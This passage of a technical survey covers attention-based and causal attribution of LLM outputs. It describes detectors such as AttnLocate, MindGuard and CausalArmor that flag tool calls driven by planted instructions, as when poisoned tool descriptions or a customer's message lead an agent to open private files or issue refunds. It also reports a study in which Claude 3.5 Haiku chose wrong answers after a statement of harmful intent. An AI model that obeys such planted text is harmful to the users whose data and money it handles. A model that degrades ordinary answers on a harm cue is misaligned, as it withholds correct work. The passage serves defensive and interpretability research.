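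A small neural network, trained on examples with known planted text, processes these features in order. It is a U-Net, a design from image analysis that compresses its input to capture the wider context and then restores the detail. For each token, it estimates whether the token belongs to an instruction that guided the call and how far it is from the instruction's start and end. A separate output estimates whether any such instruction exists. If one does, AttnLocate looks up who supplied the marked text and flags the call if the operator's rules don't allow that source to direct it.

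Gao and colleagues score the marked span by dividing the number of tokens it shares with the planted text by the number of tokens in either. The mean score was 0.743 over ten model settings and two datasets. If the planted instruction is 40 tokens long, a 40-token span that starts six tokens too late scores about the same (34/46, or 0.739). On average, AttnLocate detected 93.4% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 6.7%.

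Attention sinks can also cause false alarms, so during training the detector's errors on harmless tokens count three times as much if those tokens receive more than ten times the average attention. This penalty reduced the false alarm rate from 41.7% to 5.6%, while the share of attacks detected fell from 94.6% to 92.7%.

Gao and colleagues compared AttnLocate with MindGuard and TracLLM, the method that scores passages by removing and adding text:

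| Method | Qwen3-8B, thinking: detected / false alarms | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard | 0.813 / 0.117 | 0.807 / 0.094 | 0.747 / 0.151 |
| TracLLM | 0.900 / 0.129 | 0.887 / 0.174 | 0.873 / 0.149 |
| AttnLocate | 0.927 / 0.056 | 0.910 / 0.059 | 0.947 / 0.070 |

AttnLocate's lead over MindGuard is less certain than it looks in this table. In MindGuard's own tests on Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, a threshold of 0.5 detected 95.1% of attacks with a 7.1% false alarm rate, which is about as good as AttnLocate. The choice of test cases or threshold might explain why MindGuard did worse in this table. Unfamiliarity with MindGuard probably doesn't, since the two papers share several researchers. AttnLocate also had the advantage of a separate detector trained for each model and dataset, while MindGuard needs no training.

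AttnLocate performed worse as contexts got longer. The mean overlap fell from 0.81 in contexts of up to 256 tokens to 0.70 in those above 2,048, and the detection rate fell from 97.2% to 85.7%. The false alarm rate also fell, from 7.1% to 1.6%, which suggests that the detector's scores are lower overall in longer contexts. A lower threshold might recover some of the missed attacks, but it would not improve the overlap. Many agents work with contexts far longer than 2,048 tokens.

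A detector trained on Qwen3-8B in thinking mode also worked on other models without retraining. The table compares it with detectors trained on each model's own data:

| Model | AUC, own detector | AUC, transferred | Overlap, own detector | Overlap, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.949 | 0.867 | 0.720 | 0.797 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.944 | 0.909 | 0.708 | 0.719 |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking | 0.950 | 0.904 | 0.730 | 0.730 |
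| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, thinking | 0.975 | 0.921 | 0.748 | 0.736 |
| Phi-4, thinking | 0.944 | 0.859 | 0.858 | 0.658 |

The transferred detector was always worse than a model's own detector at telling attacks from harmless calls. It marked spans about as well on the Qwen-based models, but much less well on Phi-4. It marked them better on Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off, perhaps because that model follows planted instructions so rarely that its own detector has little to train on. AT2's coefficients could not transfer like this because they belong to individual heads, but AttnLocate averages over heads first, so its features have the same meaning in every model.

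### Whether the marked text drove the call

The labels in these tests are based on the fact that someone planted an instruction and the model followed it. This is good evidence that the instruction caused the model's action, since a model asked to create a folder would be unlikely to open an unrelated private file if nothing in its context had suggested it. But the labels weren't made by removing spans one at a time, so they can't show how much each part of the context contributed, or whether the request and the planted text were both necessary.

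Harmless calls from poisoned contexts are a useful control. The planted instruction is still in the context, so a detector that only recognised suspicious text would flag these calls too. At a threshold of 0.9, MindGuard flagged 91.2% of the attacks on Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off, but only 0.9% of these harmless calls. The attention weights therefore distinguish instructions the model followed from those it ignored.

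The difference could also arise because a call that follows an instruction resembles it, often repeating a file name or address from it. Attention between matching words could raise the score even if other computations had determined the choice. To test this, researchers could take a context in which the model ignored the instruction and have the model process the harmful call as if it had written that call itself. If the ratio were as high as in a real attack, it would mostly measure the resemblance.

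Removing a source tests its influence more directly. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) does this for the user's request and for each tool result. It measures a source's influence as the fall in the tool call's log-probability when the source is removed, divided by the number of tokens in the call. By default, the system intervenes when a tool result has more influence than the request. It cleans that result, hides the model's later reasoning and lets the model choose again. In a test with attacks that adapted to the conversation, this cut the attacks' success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7% and made harmless tasks take 38% longer. The influence scores are computed with a smaller proxy model, Gemma-3-12B, so they measure influence on the proxy rather than on the model that made the call.

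Kim and colleagues treat tool descriptions as trusted and do not score them, but the same calculation would work for poisoned descriptions. The servers in MCPTox have about eight tools each, so removing each description and the request, one at a time, would take around ten extra runs per call. This is practical for a sample of calls and would show whether MindGuard's ratios match the effects of removal. The called tool would need separate treatment, because without its description the model has little reason to use that name.

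Even a correct measurement of influence doesn't show whether a call went against the user's wishes. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built 24 pairs of cases in which the user authorised the same action and the agent made the same call. The cases in each pair differed only in where one required value came from. For example, the user asks for a transfer to Alice and either gives her account number or leaves the agent to look it up with a banking tool.

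They computed the influence of the request minus that of the tool result, a margin modelled on CausalArmor's. Moving the value to the tool result lowered the margin in all 24 pairs, by an average of 1.18 with a Llama model as the scorer and 1.01 with a Gemma model. Changing the action to one the user had not authorised lowered it by only about half as much, 0.53 and 0.46. The measure correctly showed that the tool result had supplied the value, but by CausalArmor's criterion this made a harmless call look more like an attack. *AttriGuard* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing against what the agent would do if outside text still supplied facts and parameters but no longer steered it.

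MindGuard's ratio could also raise a false alarm on a harmless lookup. If the model copies an account number from an earlier tool result, the request and the called tool might score only 10 and 20 millionths for that argument, and an unrelated tool 36. The ratio would be 36/30, or 1.2, which is enough for an alarm. Nearly all the attention went to the legitimate result, but the ratio leaves that result out. MindGuard's clean test could not reveal such false alarms because it used only the first turn of each conversation, before any tool had returned a result.

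### Ordinary calls

Most tool calls that people want explained involve no planted text. The agent may just have chosen the wrong tool. Chen studied such errors on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use, with three models and 300 tasks. In 198 cases the model ranked a wrong tool first. In 80% of these cases, the correct tool's description had still received the most attention of all the candidates, compared with 21% expected by chance. Someone using the attention log to find which description led to the call would usually have picked a tool that the model did not choose.

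Part of this result comes from how the test picked a tool. The program computed the probability of each candidate's name, adjusted for length, and took the highest. This gave the right tool in 78.0% of the 900 cases, leaving 198 errors. When the models wrote their calls freely, they named the right tool in 92.9% of cases, leaving about 64 errors. So in at least two-thirds of the 198 errors, the model would have named the right tool if it had written the call freely. The attention weights may have predicted what the model would write better than the test's scoring did.

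Unlike MindGuard, Chen also changed the weights. Adding 8 to the attention scores of the correct tool's description, in every layer and head, corrected 90.9% of the errors and spoiled 2.7% of the right choices. But adding 8 multiplies a token's attention weight before normalization by almost 3,000, far more than a typical difference between two descriptions. When the models wrote freely, the same change cut the share of correct names from 92.9% to about 20%, while adding only 2 corrected 67% of the errors and spoiled 4% of the right choices. These experiments show that forcing up attention to a description can change which tool the model picks, but they don't establish what the original weights did in the original call.

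The timing of the weights also matters. To tell right tool choices from wrong ones, Chen compared the attention to the correct tool with the average for the others. On the benchmark, this difference had an AUC of 0.893 with the weights of the generated tokens and 0.787 with those of the last prompt token, which exist before the model writes anything. On airline tasks with several steps, the generated tokens' weights separated right choices from wrong ones almost perfectly, but the last prompt token's weights reached AUCs of only 0.48 and 0.73 on the two models that made enough errors to test. MindGuard's name score also includes the weights of the name's own tokens. The last of these weights come too late to have caused the choice of tool, but they can still help detect an attack.

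## Influence that passes through text the model wrote earlier

AttnLocate leaves out the reasoning that a model writes before a tool call, although an instruction can influence the call through that reasoning. Ordinary answers raise the same problem. Suppose a customer bought a kettle in March 2025 and asks when the warranty ends. A document in the context says that the warranty lasts 24 months. The model writes two steps of reasoning, "The warranty lasts 24 months" and "So it ends in March 2027", and then answers "March 2027". The table gives invented average attention weights, ignoring attention sinks and weights within a sentence:

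| Text being written | Document | Question | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Step 2 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 | – |
| Answer | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

A log of the answer's tokens alone gives the document a score of 0.02, the lowest of the four, although the 24 months came from the document.

Measurements on a real model show the same pattern. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B retrieve several facts from a long text, then traced its answers back with AttnLRP, the relevance method. The model's reasoning received about 80% of the attribution, and over 90% when it was longer. The ranking of input tokens by attribution also got worse, with the share of needed tokens in the top tenth falling from 26% when the model answered directly to below 10% when it reasoned first. AttnLRP follows influence through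 every layer, so correcting for mixing between layers does not solve this problem.

### Removing the document before or after the reasoning

Ablating the document can give very different results depending on whether the model's earlier reasoning is kept. If an experimenter removes the document but keeps the two reasoning steps, the probability of "March 2027" might fall only from 0.98 to 0.97, because step 2 still contains the date. If the experimenter removes the steps too and lets the model start again, it has to guess the length of the warranty, and "March 2027" might appear in only 10% of new answers.

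For a context *C*, an answer *Y* and possible reasoning texts *R*, the probability of the answer is

$$p(Y \mid C) = \sum_R p(R \mid C)\; p(Y \mid C, R)$$

Removing the document while keeping the reasoning fixed measures the change in the second factor, for the one text that the model wrote. This tests whether the answer still depended on the document once the reasoning existed. Regenerating the reasoning without the document lets both factors change, so it tests whether the document affected the outcome.

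The fixed-text test includes some indirect influence. The words of step 1 stay the same, but the vectors at their positions change because the model now computes them without the document. The test misses only the document's influence on which words the model generated in step 1.

A third option is to count the reasoning as part of the decision. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the log-probability of the whole stored response falls when end-of-sequence tokens replace the context tokens. If removing the document lowers the probability of step 1 from 0.5 to 0.02, that step alone adds ln 25, or 3.2, to the document's score. The model doesn't have to generate any new text, but the score also includes influence on wording that had no effect on the answer.

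### CAGE adds up the paths

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method called CAGE, which combines direct and indirect influence in one score. CAGE treats every prompt token and generated token as a point in a graph and works as follows:

1. An existing attribution method scores the influence of all earlier tokens on each generated token.
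2. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the scores for each generated token so that they sum to 1. These are the weights of the arrows in the graph.
3. It multiplies the weights along each path from a prompt token to the output and adds up the paths.

If *A* is the table of weights, with one row for each token being explained and zeros in the prompt's rows, the total influence is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

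The power of *A* is the number of arrows in the path. The sum ends because arrows only run from earlier to later tokens. The calculation resembles attention rollout but follows influence from token to token instead of layer to layer.

In the warranty example, the document's total influence on step 1 is 0.90. For step 2 it is 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.59. For the answer, it is

$$0.02 + 0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.80 \times 0.59 = 0.582$$

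The question gets the remaining 0.418. The document now ranks first, although its direct weight was a quarter of the question's.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. The tasks were maths word problems with irrelevant sentences added (Math), copying some of the facts in a list (Facts), and questions that require combining information and reasoning about it (MorehopQA). They compared CAGE with adding up only the direct scores from the prompt, for five attribution methods. To measure faithfulness, they replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded how quickly the probability of the original output fell. Each cell gives the area under that curve with direct scores and then with CAGE, and lower is better:

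| Attribution method | Llama 8B, MorehopQA | Qwen 8B, MorehopQA | Llama 8B, Math | Qwen 8B, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.474 → 0.412 | 0.395 → 0.361 | 0.429 → 0.412 | 0.204 → 0.196 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.470 → 0.418 | 0.383 → 0.369 | 0.429 → 0.409 | 0.223 → 0.218 |
| Removing sentences, change in the output's probability | 0.341 → 0.307 | 0.305 → 0.230 | 0.285 → 0.221 | 0.195 → 0.154 |
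| Removing sentences, change in all word probabilities | 0.332 → 0.320 | 0.249 → 0.236 | 0.238 → 0.222 | 0.161 → 0.158 |
| Replacing words with plausible ones | 0.358 → 0.319 | 0.307 → 0.233 | 0.277 → 0.218 | 0.202 → 0.149 |

CAGE improved every result in the faithfulness tests, by an average of 11% on MorehopQA and Facts and 16% on Math. The average gain of up to 40% reported in the abstract comes from a different measure, which checks whether the attribution is spread fairly evenly over the original sentences of a maths problem. That measure compares the scores with what a person would expect, so it is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

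The size of the gain depended on the attribution method. In the table, CAGE improved attention × integrated gradients by 2% to 11%, the first kind of sentence removal by 10% to 25%, and the second by 2% to 7%. Walker and Ewetz did not test attention weights alone, although these would fit the graph well because they are never negative and already sum to 1.

But attention sinks would distort such a graph. If a start token took half the weight in every row of the warranty example, all the other weights would be halved. The document's total would fall to 0.097 and the question's to 0.119, reversing their order. This is because the sink halves the influence passed on at each step, and most of the document's influence passes through more steps than the question's. Anyone applying CAGE to an attention log therefore has to deal with the sinks first.

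CAGE also assumes that influence multiplies along a path. If step 1 had copied both the warranty period and a phone number from the document, step 2 would inherit influence from the sentence with the phone number, even though step 2 used only the warranty period. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), which builds this kind of graph from attention weights, acknowledges that raw attention mixes useful structure with noise and that very long contexts may add more noise.

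### Working backwards in a few steps

Filling in the whole table takes a lot of computation if the attribution method handles one generated token at a time. Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, works backwards from the answer instead. It first scores everything before the answer, including the reasoning. It then repeats the calculation with the reasoning tokens as the text to be explained, weighted by their scores from the first round.

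FlashTrace can score a whole span at once because an attention head multiplies the same transformed value vector by a different weight for each token being written. FlashTrace adds up the weights first, so it handles each vector only once. Each round takes about as much computation as one forward pass, and Pan and colleagues report a speedup of more than 130 times over existing methods. Even one extra round made the attributions more faithful.

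DeltaTrace runs the model on the stored response with and without the context tokens, then divides the measured change among those tokens in one backward pass. A token that made the response less likely gets a negative score, which CAGE would have set to zero. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds and FlashTrace took 12.2. DeltaTrace also handles linear-attention layers. On Qwen3.5-9B, which has both linear and standard attention layers, it ranked all the supporting facts for a HotpotQA question near the top in 96% of cases, compared with 58% for FlashTrace. DeltaTrace can run with just the stored text and the model, but not with just an attention log.

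The same problem occurs across turns when a model uses tools in a conversation. Tang and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". A single round of attribution identified a tool result confirming the cancellation, which does not mention insurance. The claim came from the customer's health reason and an insurance entry in a much earlier tool result, which the agent had combined in an intermediate message.

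The program Tokengeist finds the three highest-scoring earlier turns, then does the same for each of those until it reaches messages from the user or the system. A tool result contains no text from the model, so the program follows a fixed link from the result to the call that requested it. Tracing turns back this way raised the share of original sources found in the TauBench conversations from 18% to 87%, averaged over four models and two methods (average attention and AT2).

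Much of that gain comes from repeating the search rather than from attention. Repetition still raised the share from 40% to 77% when the program ranked turns by text similarity. But text similarity was poor at identifying which turn depended on which, and attention was much better, so attention's main contribution was to find the intermediate links.

Repeating the search took three to four times as long as running it once, or a little over a second per statement on TauBench with average attention. An agent that traces its own output needs no extra run for the first step if it logged the final turn's attention, and none for the later steps if it logged every turn's.

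### Thought Anchors: attention against two causal tests

Few studies have compared attention within a model's reasoning with the effects of changing that reasoning. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did so with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten difficult maths problems and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences. The researchers measured the importance of a sentence in three ways:

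- **Resampling.** The model continued 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. The researchers compared the final answers, counting only continuations in which a sentence with a different meaning had taken the original's place. To measure the effect on a later sentence, they checked how often a similar one still appeared.
- **Receiver heads.** They looked for heads that concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences, and measured how much attention each sentence received from later ones through these heads. They ignored the nearest sentences.
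- **Masking.** They hid one sentence from all later tokens, in every layer and head, and measured how much the model's predictions for the existing text changed.

Resampling includes indirect effects, because the model rewrites everything after the sentence. Masking keeps the text fixed and is meant to isolate the direct effect.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first settled on 20, then proposed in sentence 13 to convert the number to decimal, which led it to the correct answer of 19. Resampling identified sentence 13 as the most important. An older test, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, did not detect its importance because the model had not yet done the calculation at that point.

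The measures agreed only weakly:

| Measures compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 |
| Receiver heads and masking | 0.19 |
| Masking and resampling | 0.20 |
| Masking and resampling, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |

The correlation between receiver heads and resampling was positive in 18 of the 20 solutions, so attention carries some information about which sentences matter. But a correlation of 0.22 is far too low to identify the important sentences in a particular solution. The two causal measures agreed with each other no better, so attention isn't the only reason for the weak agreement. The causal measures also capture different effects, and using 100 continuations leaves some random error.

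Each method has weaknesses. A sentence's position affects its receiver-head score, because later sentences compete with more text for attention but are closer to the sentences that follow them. Masking puts the model in a situation that didn't occur in training. Bogdan and colleagues also switched off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads. Accuracy fell from 64% to 28% when they chose the strongest receiver heads, and to 37% when they chose other heads in the same layers. The receiver heads therefore matter somewhat more than others for reaching an answer, but this doesn't show that the sentences they attend to are the ones that matter.

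Receiver heads are still attractive because they need less compute than resampling. If continuations are about as long as the original text, resampling every sentence of one 4,200-token solution requires generating around 30 million tokens, while the attention weights come from the run itself.

### Finding the influential steps of an agent

An agent's record can contain dozens of messages, tool calls and results, and the agent often decides on an action before the step that performs it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a support agent that follows an instruction hidden in a customer's message and decides to give a refund before it calls the refund tool. Later steps can also look more faulty than the one that caused a failure, because they inherit its error (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, 2026).

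Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, search in two stages. They first show the model the record one component at a time, where a component is a single message, reasoning step, tool call or result. After each component *C*ᵢ, they compute the probability of the final action *a*. The component's score is the gain

$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_{i-1})$$

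In the warranty example, suppose the probability of "March 2027" is 0.02 after the question, 0.30 after the document, 0.40 after step 1 and 0.98 after step 2. The gains are 2.71 for the document, 0.29 for step 1 and 0.90 for step 2. The document ranks first because it comes before the steps that repeat its content. With a harder calculation, the probability might stay low until step 2, which would then get most of the credit. If two documents state the same fact, the earlier one gets nearly all the credit.

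The second stage scores the sentences of the highest-ranked components. Each sentence's score is the sum of two terms. The first is the drop in the action's log-probability when the sentence is removed. The second compares the action's log-probability given that sentence alone with its log-probability given the whole record up to that point. In one case, an agent asked to identify a country from a library catalogue wrongly answered Belarus. The method traced the answer to the agent's first web search, and within it to an article title containing the word "Belarusian".

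The amount of computation depends on the number of components and sentences. With 20 components before the action, and three selected components of 15 sentences each, the method needs 20 scores for the first stage and 90 for the second. The first 20 take little computation if the software keeps the key-value cache, because each new prefix extends the previous one. The other 90 need separate runs, some on most of the record and some on a single sentence.

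The evidence for accuracy is limited to nine records from Llama-3.1-70B. In 94% of cases, all five human annotators had marked the top-ranked sentence, compared with 83% for both ContextCite and removing one sentence at a time. A gradient method reached 70% but ran out of memory on some long records. These figures cover only sentences within components that the first stage selected, so they do not measure how often that stage finds the right components. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) provides records with annotated components for comparing methods more systematically.

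### What to save when a decision takes many steps

To trace these paths, the log needs the rows for all the intermediate text as well as those for the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B with 10,000 context tokens, 4,208 tokens of reasoning (the average in *Thought Anchors*) and a 20-token answer, the options are:

| Saved data | Size | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| All weights for the answer | 0.6 GB | Direct attention only |
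| All weights for every generated token | 105 GB | Paths through the reasoning, for any choice of heads |
| Weights for every generated token, averaged over layers and heads | 0.1 GB | Paths based on average attention |
| Token IDs | 57 KB | Replay, and from it any of the above |

Tracing influence through text the model wrote earlier requires treating the reasoning sentences as sources too, so saving attention sums only for passages of the prompt doesn't work. FlashTrace also weights the reasoning tokens by their scores from the previous round, so a logger can't add up their attention rows in advance.

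For most systems, replay is the practical choice. An agent's software may shorten or delete old messages between calls, so the operator has to save the exact context of each call, not just the final conversation. The record should also link each tool result to the call that produced it, since attention weights cannot supply that link.

Replaying the stored text recovers the paths the model could have used, but measuring the full effect of a document requires generating the text again. The operator needs the original sampling settings, and has to run the model several times with and without the document because the outcome varies by chance. Without the document, an agent may also make tool calls that it didn't make the first time. The log won't contain their results, so the experiment needs working or simulated tools.

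## Explaining why a head attended where it did

An attention weight doesn't record which property of a token the head attended to, or what information the head passed on. Suppose a model enters the wrong person's name in a form, and the log shows that one head gave that name a weight of 0.7. The head may have attended to it because it was a name, because it followed the word "Aunt", or because an earlier layer had marked it as the answer. These explanations predict different mistakes on other forms, but the log is compatible with all three.

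In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method to tell such explanations apart. They tested it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's production models.

### What attribution graphs left out

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to approximate the vector at each position as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and its activation measures how strongly the feature is present in the vector. Researchers name a feature after the texts that activate it most, so a label such as "name of an aunt or uncle" is a human interpretation.

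An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model arrived at one output token. Its nodes are the active features, and its arrows show how much one feature influenced another. Earlier graphs treated the attention weights as fixed numbers. This kept these influences linear and easy to compute, but the graphs couldn't show which heads carried the information or why those heads attended where they did.

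Haiku continues one of the prompts, "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", with "Sally". The earlier graph had a strong arrow from the first "Sally" to the output, but that arrow is hardly more informative than a large weight in a log. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces an image model, still treats attention as fixed and calls explaining it a "separate, harder problem".

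### Splitting a score into pairs of features

The score before the softmax is a product of a query and a key, and the head computes both from the vectors entering the layer. If *x*ₜ is the vector at the current position and *x*ᵢ the vector at an earlier one, the score is

$$s = x_t^\top W x_i$$

where *W* combines the head's query and key matrices and the division by √*d*. The autoencoder writes each vector as a sum of features *f* multiplied by their activations *z*, plus a constant *b* and an error *e* that the dictionary misses:

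$$x_t = \sum_a z_a f_a + b + e_t, \qquad x_i = \sum_c z'_c f_c + b + e_i$$

Multiplying these out gives one term for every pair of features:

$$s = \sum_a \sum_c z_a z'_c \left(f_a^\top W f_c\right) + \text{bias terms} + \text{error terms}$$

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that the factor in brackets depends only on the model's weights, while the activations depend on the text. Two complications are normalisation, which the program has to approximate as linear, and rotary position encoding, which makes *W* depend on the distance between the tokens.

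In a variant of the prompt, the aunt's name is Mary Sue and the text stops after the second "Mary". Kamath and colleagues found two strong matches between that "Mary" and the earlier "Sue", and only weak cross terms. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, with activations in brackets:

| Feature at the second "Mary" | "Token after Mary" (1.5) | "Name of an aunt or uncle" (2) |
|---|---|---|
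| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 1.5 × 1.0 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" (1) | 1 × 1.5 × (−0.2) = −0.3 | 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |

The four terms add up to 4.5. Adding the bias terms (0.7) and error terms (−0.2) gives a score of 5.0. The head attends to "Sue" mostly because "Sue" followed "Mary" before, and partly because it belongs to an aunt's name.

These terms explain a token's score but not its attention weight, which also depends on the other tokens' scores. If "Sue" has one competitor with a score of 4, its weight is 0.73, and removing the largest term in its score lowers the weight to 0.12. If the competitor's score is 1, removing that term only lowers the weight from 0.98 to 0.73. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every token, including negative ones, but a person has to find the competitors that mattered.

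*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) measures a feature's effect on a head's attention in a way that accounts for competition between tokens. It removes the feature from the input, recomputes all of the head's attention weights and measures how far they have moved. This requires a separate calculation for each feature.

### Crediting heads for what they carry

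Knowing why a head attended to a token is useful only if the head contributed to the output. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate how much each head contributed to an arrow in the graph. For a source feature with activation *z*ₛ and direction *f*ₛ, and a target feature with activation *z*ₜ and direction *f*ₜ in the next layer, the credit of head *h* is

$$\text{credit}_h = z_s\, z_t \left(f_t^\top O_h V_h f_s\right) a_h$$

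Here *a*ₕ is the head's attention weight from the target's position to the source's, and *V*ₕ and *O*ₕ are the matrices that turn a token's vector into what the head passes on. Suppose the activations are 2 and 1. A head with a weight of 0.6 and a bracketed factor of 0.5 gets credit of 0.6. A head with a weight of 0.9 and a bracketed factor of 0.02 gets only 0.036 despite its higher weight, because it passes on almost nothing in the target's direction.

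The formula covers a single layer because the number of routes grows too quickly as layers are added. With 32 heads per layer and the option of skipping them, five layers give 33⁵, or about 39 million, routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using features at every layer, so that each arrow crosses only one layer. But the influence through the feed-forward networks is then no longer linear, and the arrows may describe only the prompt being studied.

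### How Haiku finds "Sally"

The explanation of the first prompt has two steps. While Haiku reads the first "Sally", some heads match a "first name" feature there with a "title preceding a name" feature on "Aunt". These heads carry information about "Aunt" forward to "Sally", so the vector there includes a feature indicating that the previous token was "Aunt".

At the second "Aunt", other heads attend back to "Sally" because they attend to names in general, and more specifically to names of aunts and uncles. They then pass on "Sally", which activates features that make the model output "Sally".

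To check the second step, the researchers took the heads with the most credit, roughly 3% to 10% of the total, and removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features of the "Sally" token from the calculation of their keys. They left the token's value vectors unchanged. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. Deleting "Sally" from the text would have been a less specific test, because it would have removed both the property that attracts attention and the name to copy.

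The researchers had to change many heads, probably because others compensate when one stops attending. When they held the attention of all the other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many changes to get the same effect. An explanation based on one head could therefore be correct about that head and still fail to predict what happens without it. Kamath and colleagues did not study how position affects the match, which would matter if the text mentioned several aunts.

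### Why a banana can be yellow but not red

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked to say yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when the prompt says red instead. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model does this by recalling that bananas are yellow and comparing this with the stated colour, as one might expect.

In both prompts, the graph led back to similar features on the word "banana", but different heads carried the information. The researchers call them concordance heads and discordance heads:

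| | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| "Yellow" with "banana" | Raises the attention score | Lowers it |
| "Red" with "banana" | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Feature they activate | "Plausible properties of things" | "Discordant statements" |
| Resulting answer | Yes | No |

The researchers intervened on the yellow prompt by strengthening a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended to it more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also flip the answer, though turning "No" into "Yes" took a larger change.

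The same heads seemed to check sums. For "18+5=23?", a feature for numbers five apart matched the "5" and raised the concordance heads' attention. Replacing the 5 with a 6 reversed these effects.

Averaging attention weights across heads could hide this shift from one group of heads to the other. A log that records each head separately would capture it, but nobody could interpret the shift without knowing what the heads respond to.

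Both interventions are good evidence for the chosen prompts, but Kamath and colleagues do not report how often the method finds an explanation on random prompts.

### A refusal that works through attention

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a later, more systematic study. Researchers gave Haiku 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, the model often chose the wrong answer.

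For ordinary multiple-choice questions, certain heads match a "correct answer" feature on one of the options with a feature for being about to answer, then pass on that option's letter. After the harmful statement, the "correct answer" feature was still stronger on the right option in 93% of cases, but the heads often attended to the wrong one. The researchers traced this to a "refuse and redirect" feature in the query, which lowered the attention score when paired with "harm detection" features in the key. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the mean for 1,000 random pairs of features.

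| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 100% |
| With a statement of harmful intent | 48.1% |
| Same, with "refuse and redirect" suppressed | 93% |
| Same, with "harm detection" strengthened on the wrong option | 81% |

Suppressing the refusal feature only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well, which supports the claim that the feature acts through attention. But weakening "harm detection" on the right option did not reliably restore the answer, and the researchers could not explain how the dictionary's error interacted with the refusal feature. They describe the work as preliminary.

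A log of these heads would have accurately shown them attending to the wrong option. A reader might have concluded that the model didn't know the answer, when in most cases it did.

The LessWrong forum post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* disputes the general account. If the options come before the question, the model processes them without having seen the question, so no "correct answer" feature can form on them. Yet three Llama 3 models were at least 90% accurate on selected tasks in either order, and nearly the same heads contributed most in both. The post concludes that such a feature can't be the main mechanism, but concedes that the same heads might be used in two mechanisms.

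Later work makes that possibility more likely. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) studied one of Haiku's answer-selection heads on other texts and found that the head matched entirely different features when the model was classifying sentiment or following a dialogue.

### A large weight on the word "a"

HeadVis is an interactive tool that computes the feature pairs for any two tokens in real time, using a dictionary of 10 million features for Haiku. A token's text can be misleading. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, for example, a head attended with a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. Anyone reading a log would probably have dismissed this weight as noise.

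The strongest feature pair was Ivory Coast in the query and Zambia in the key. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia into the vector at "a". When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the weight fell to 0.08. When they replaced it with each of the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27.

The head seems to respond to places that don't belong together. In 185 test sentences, five cities were listed as belonging to one country, but one of them was foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. But Luger and colleagues could not fit many of the head's ordinary examples to this pattern.

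Explaining individual weights also doesn't give a general rule for where the head attends. Haiku's tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and another head attends from the second part to the first. Its feature pairs suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

### What the analysis costs

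For Llama-3.1-8B with 10,000 context tokens, the requirements would be roughly as follows, assuming a dictionary of 32,768 features per layer and 100 active features at each position:

| Item | Size |
|---|---|
| Attention weights for one generated token | 20 MB |
| Vectors entering every layer, whole context | 2.6 GB |
| Dictionaries for all 32 layers | 17 GB |
| Every feature pair for one generated token | 205 GB |

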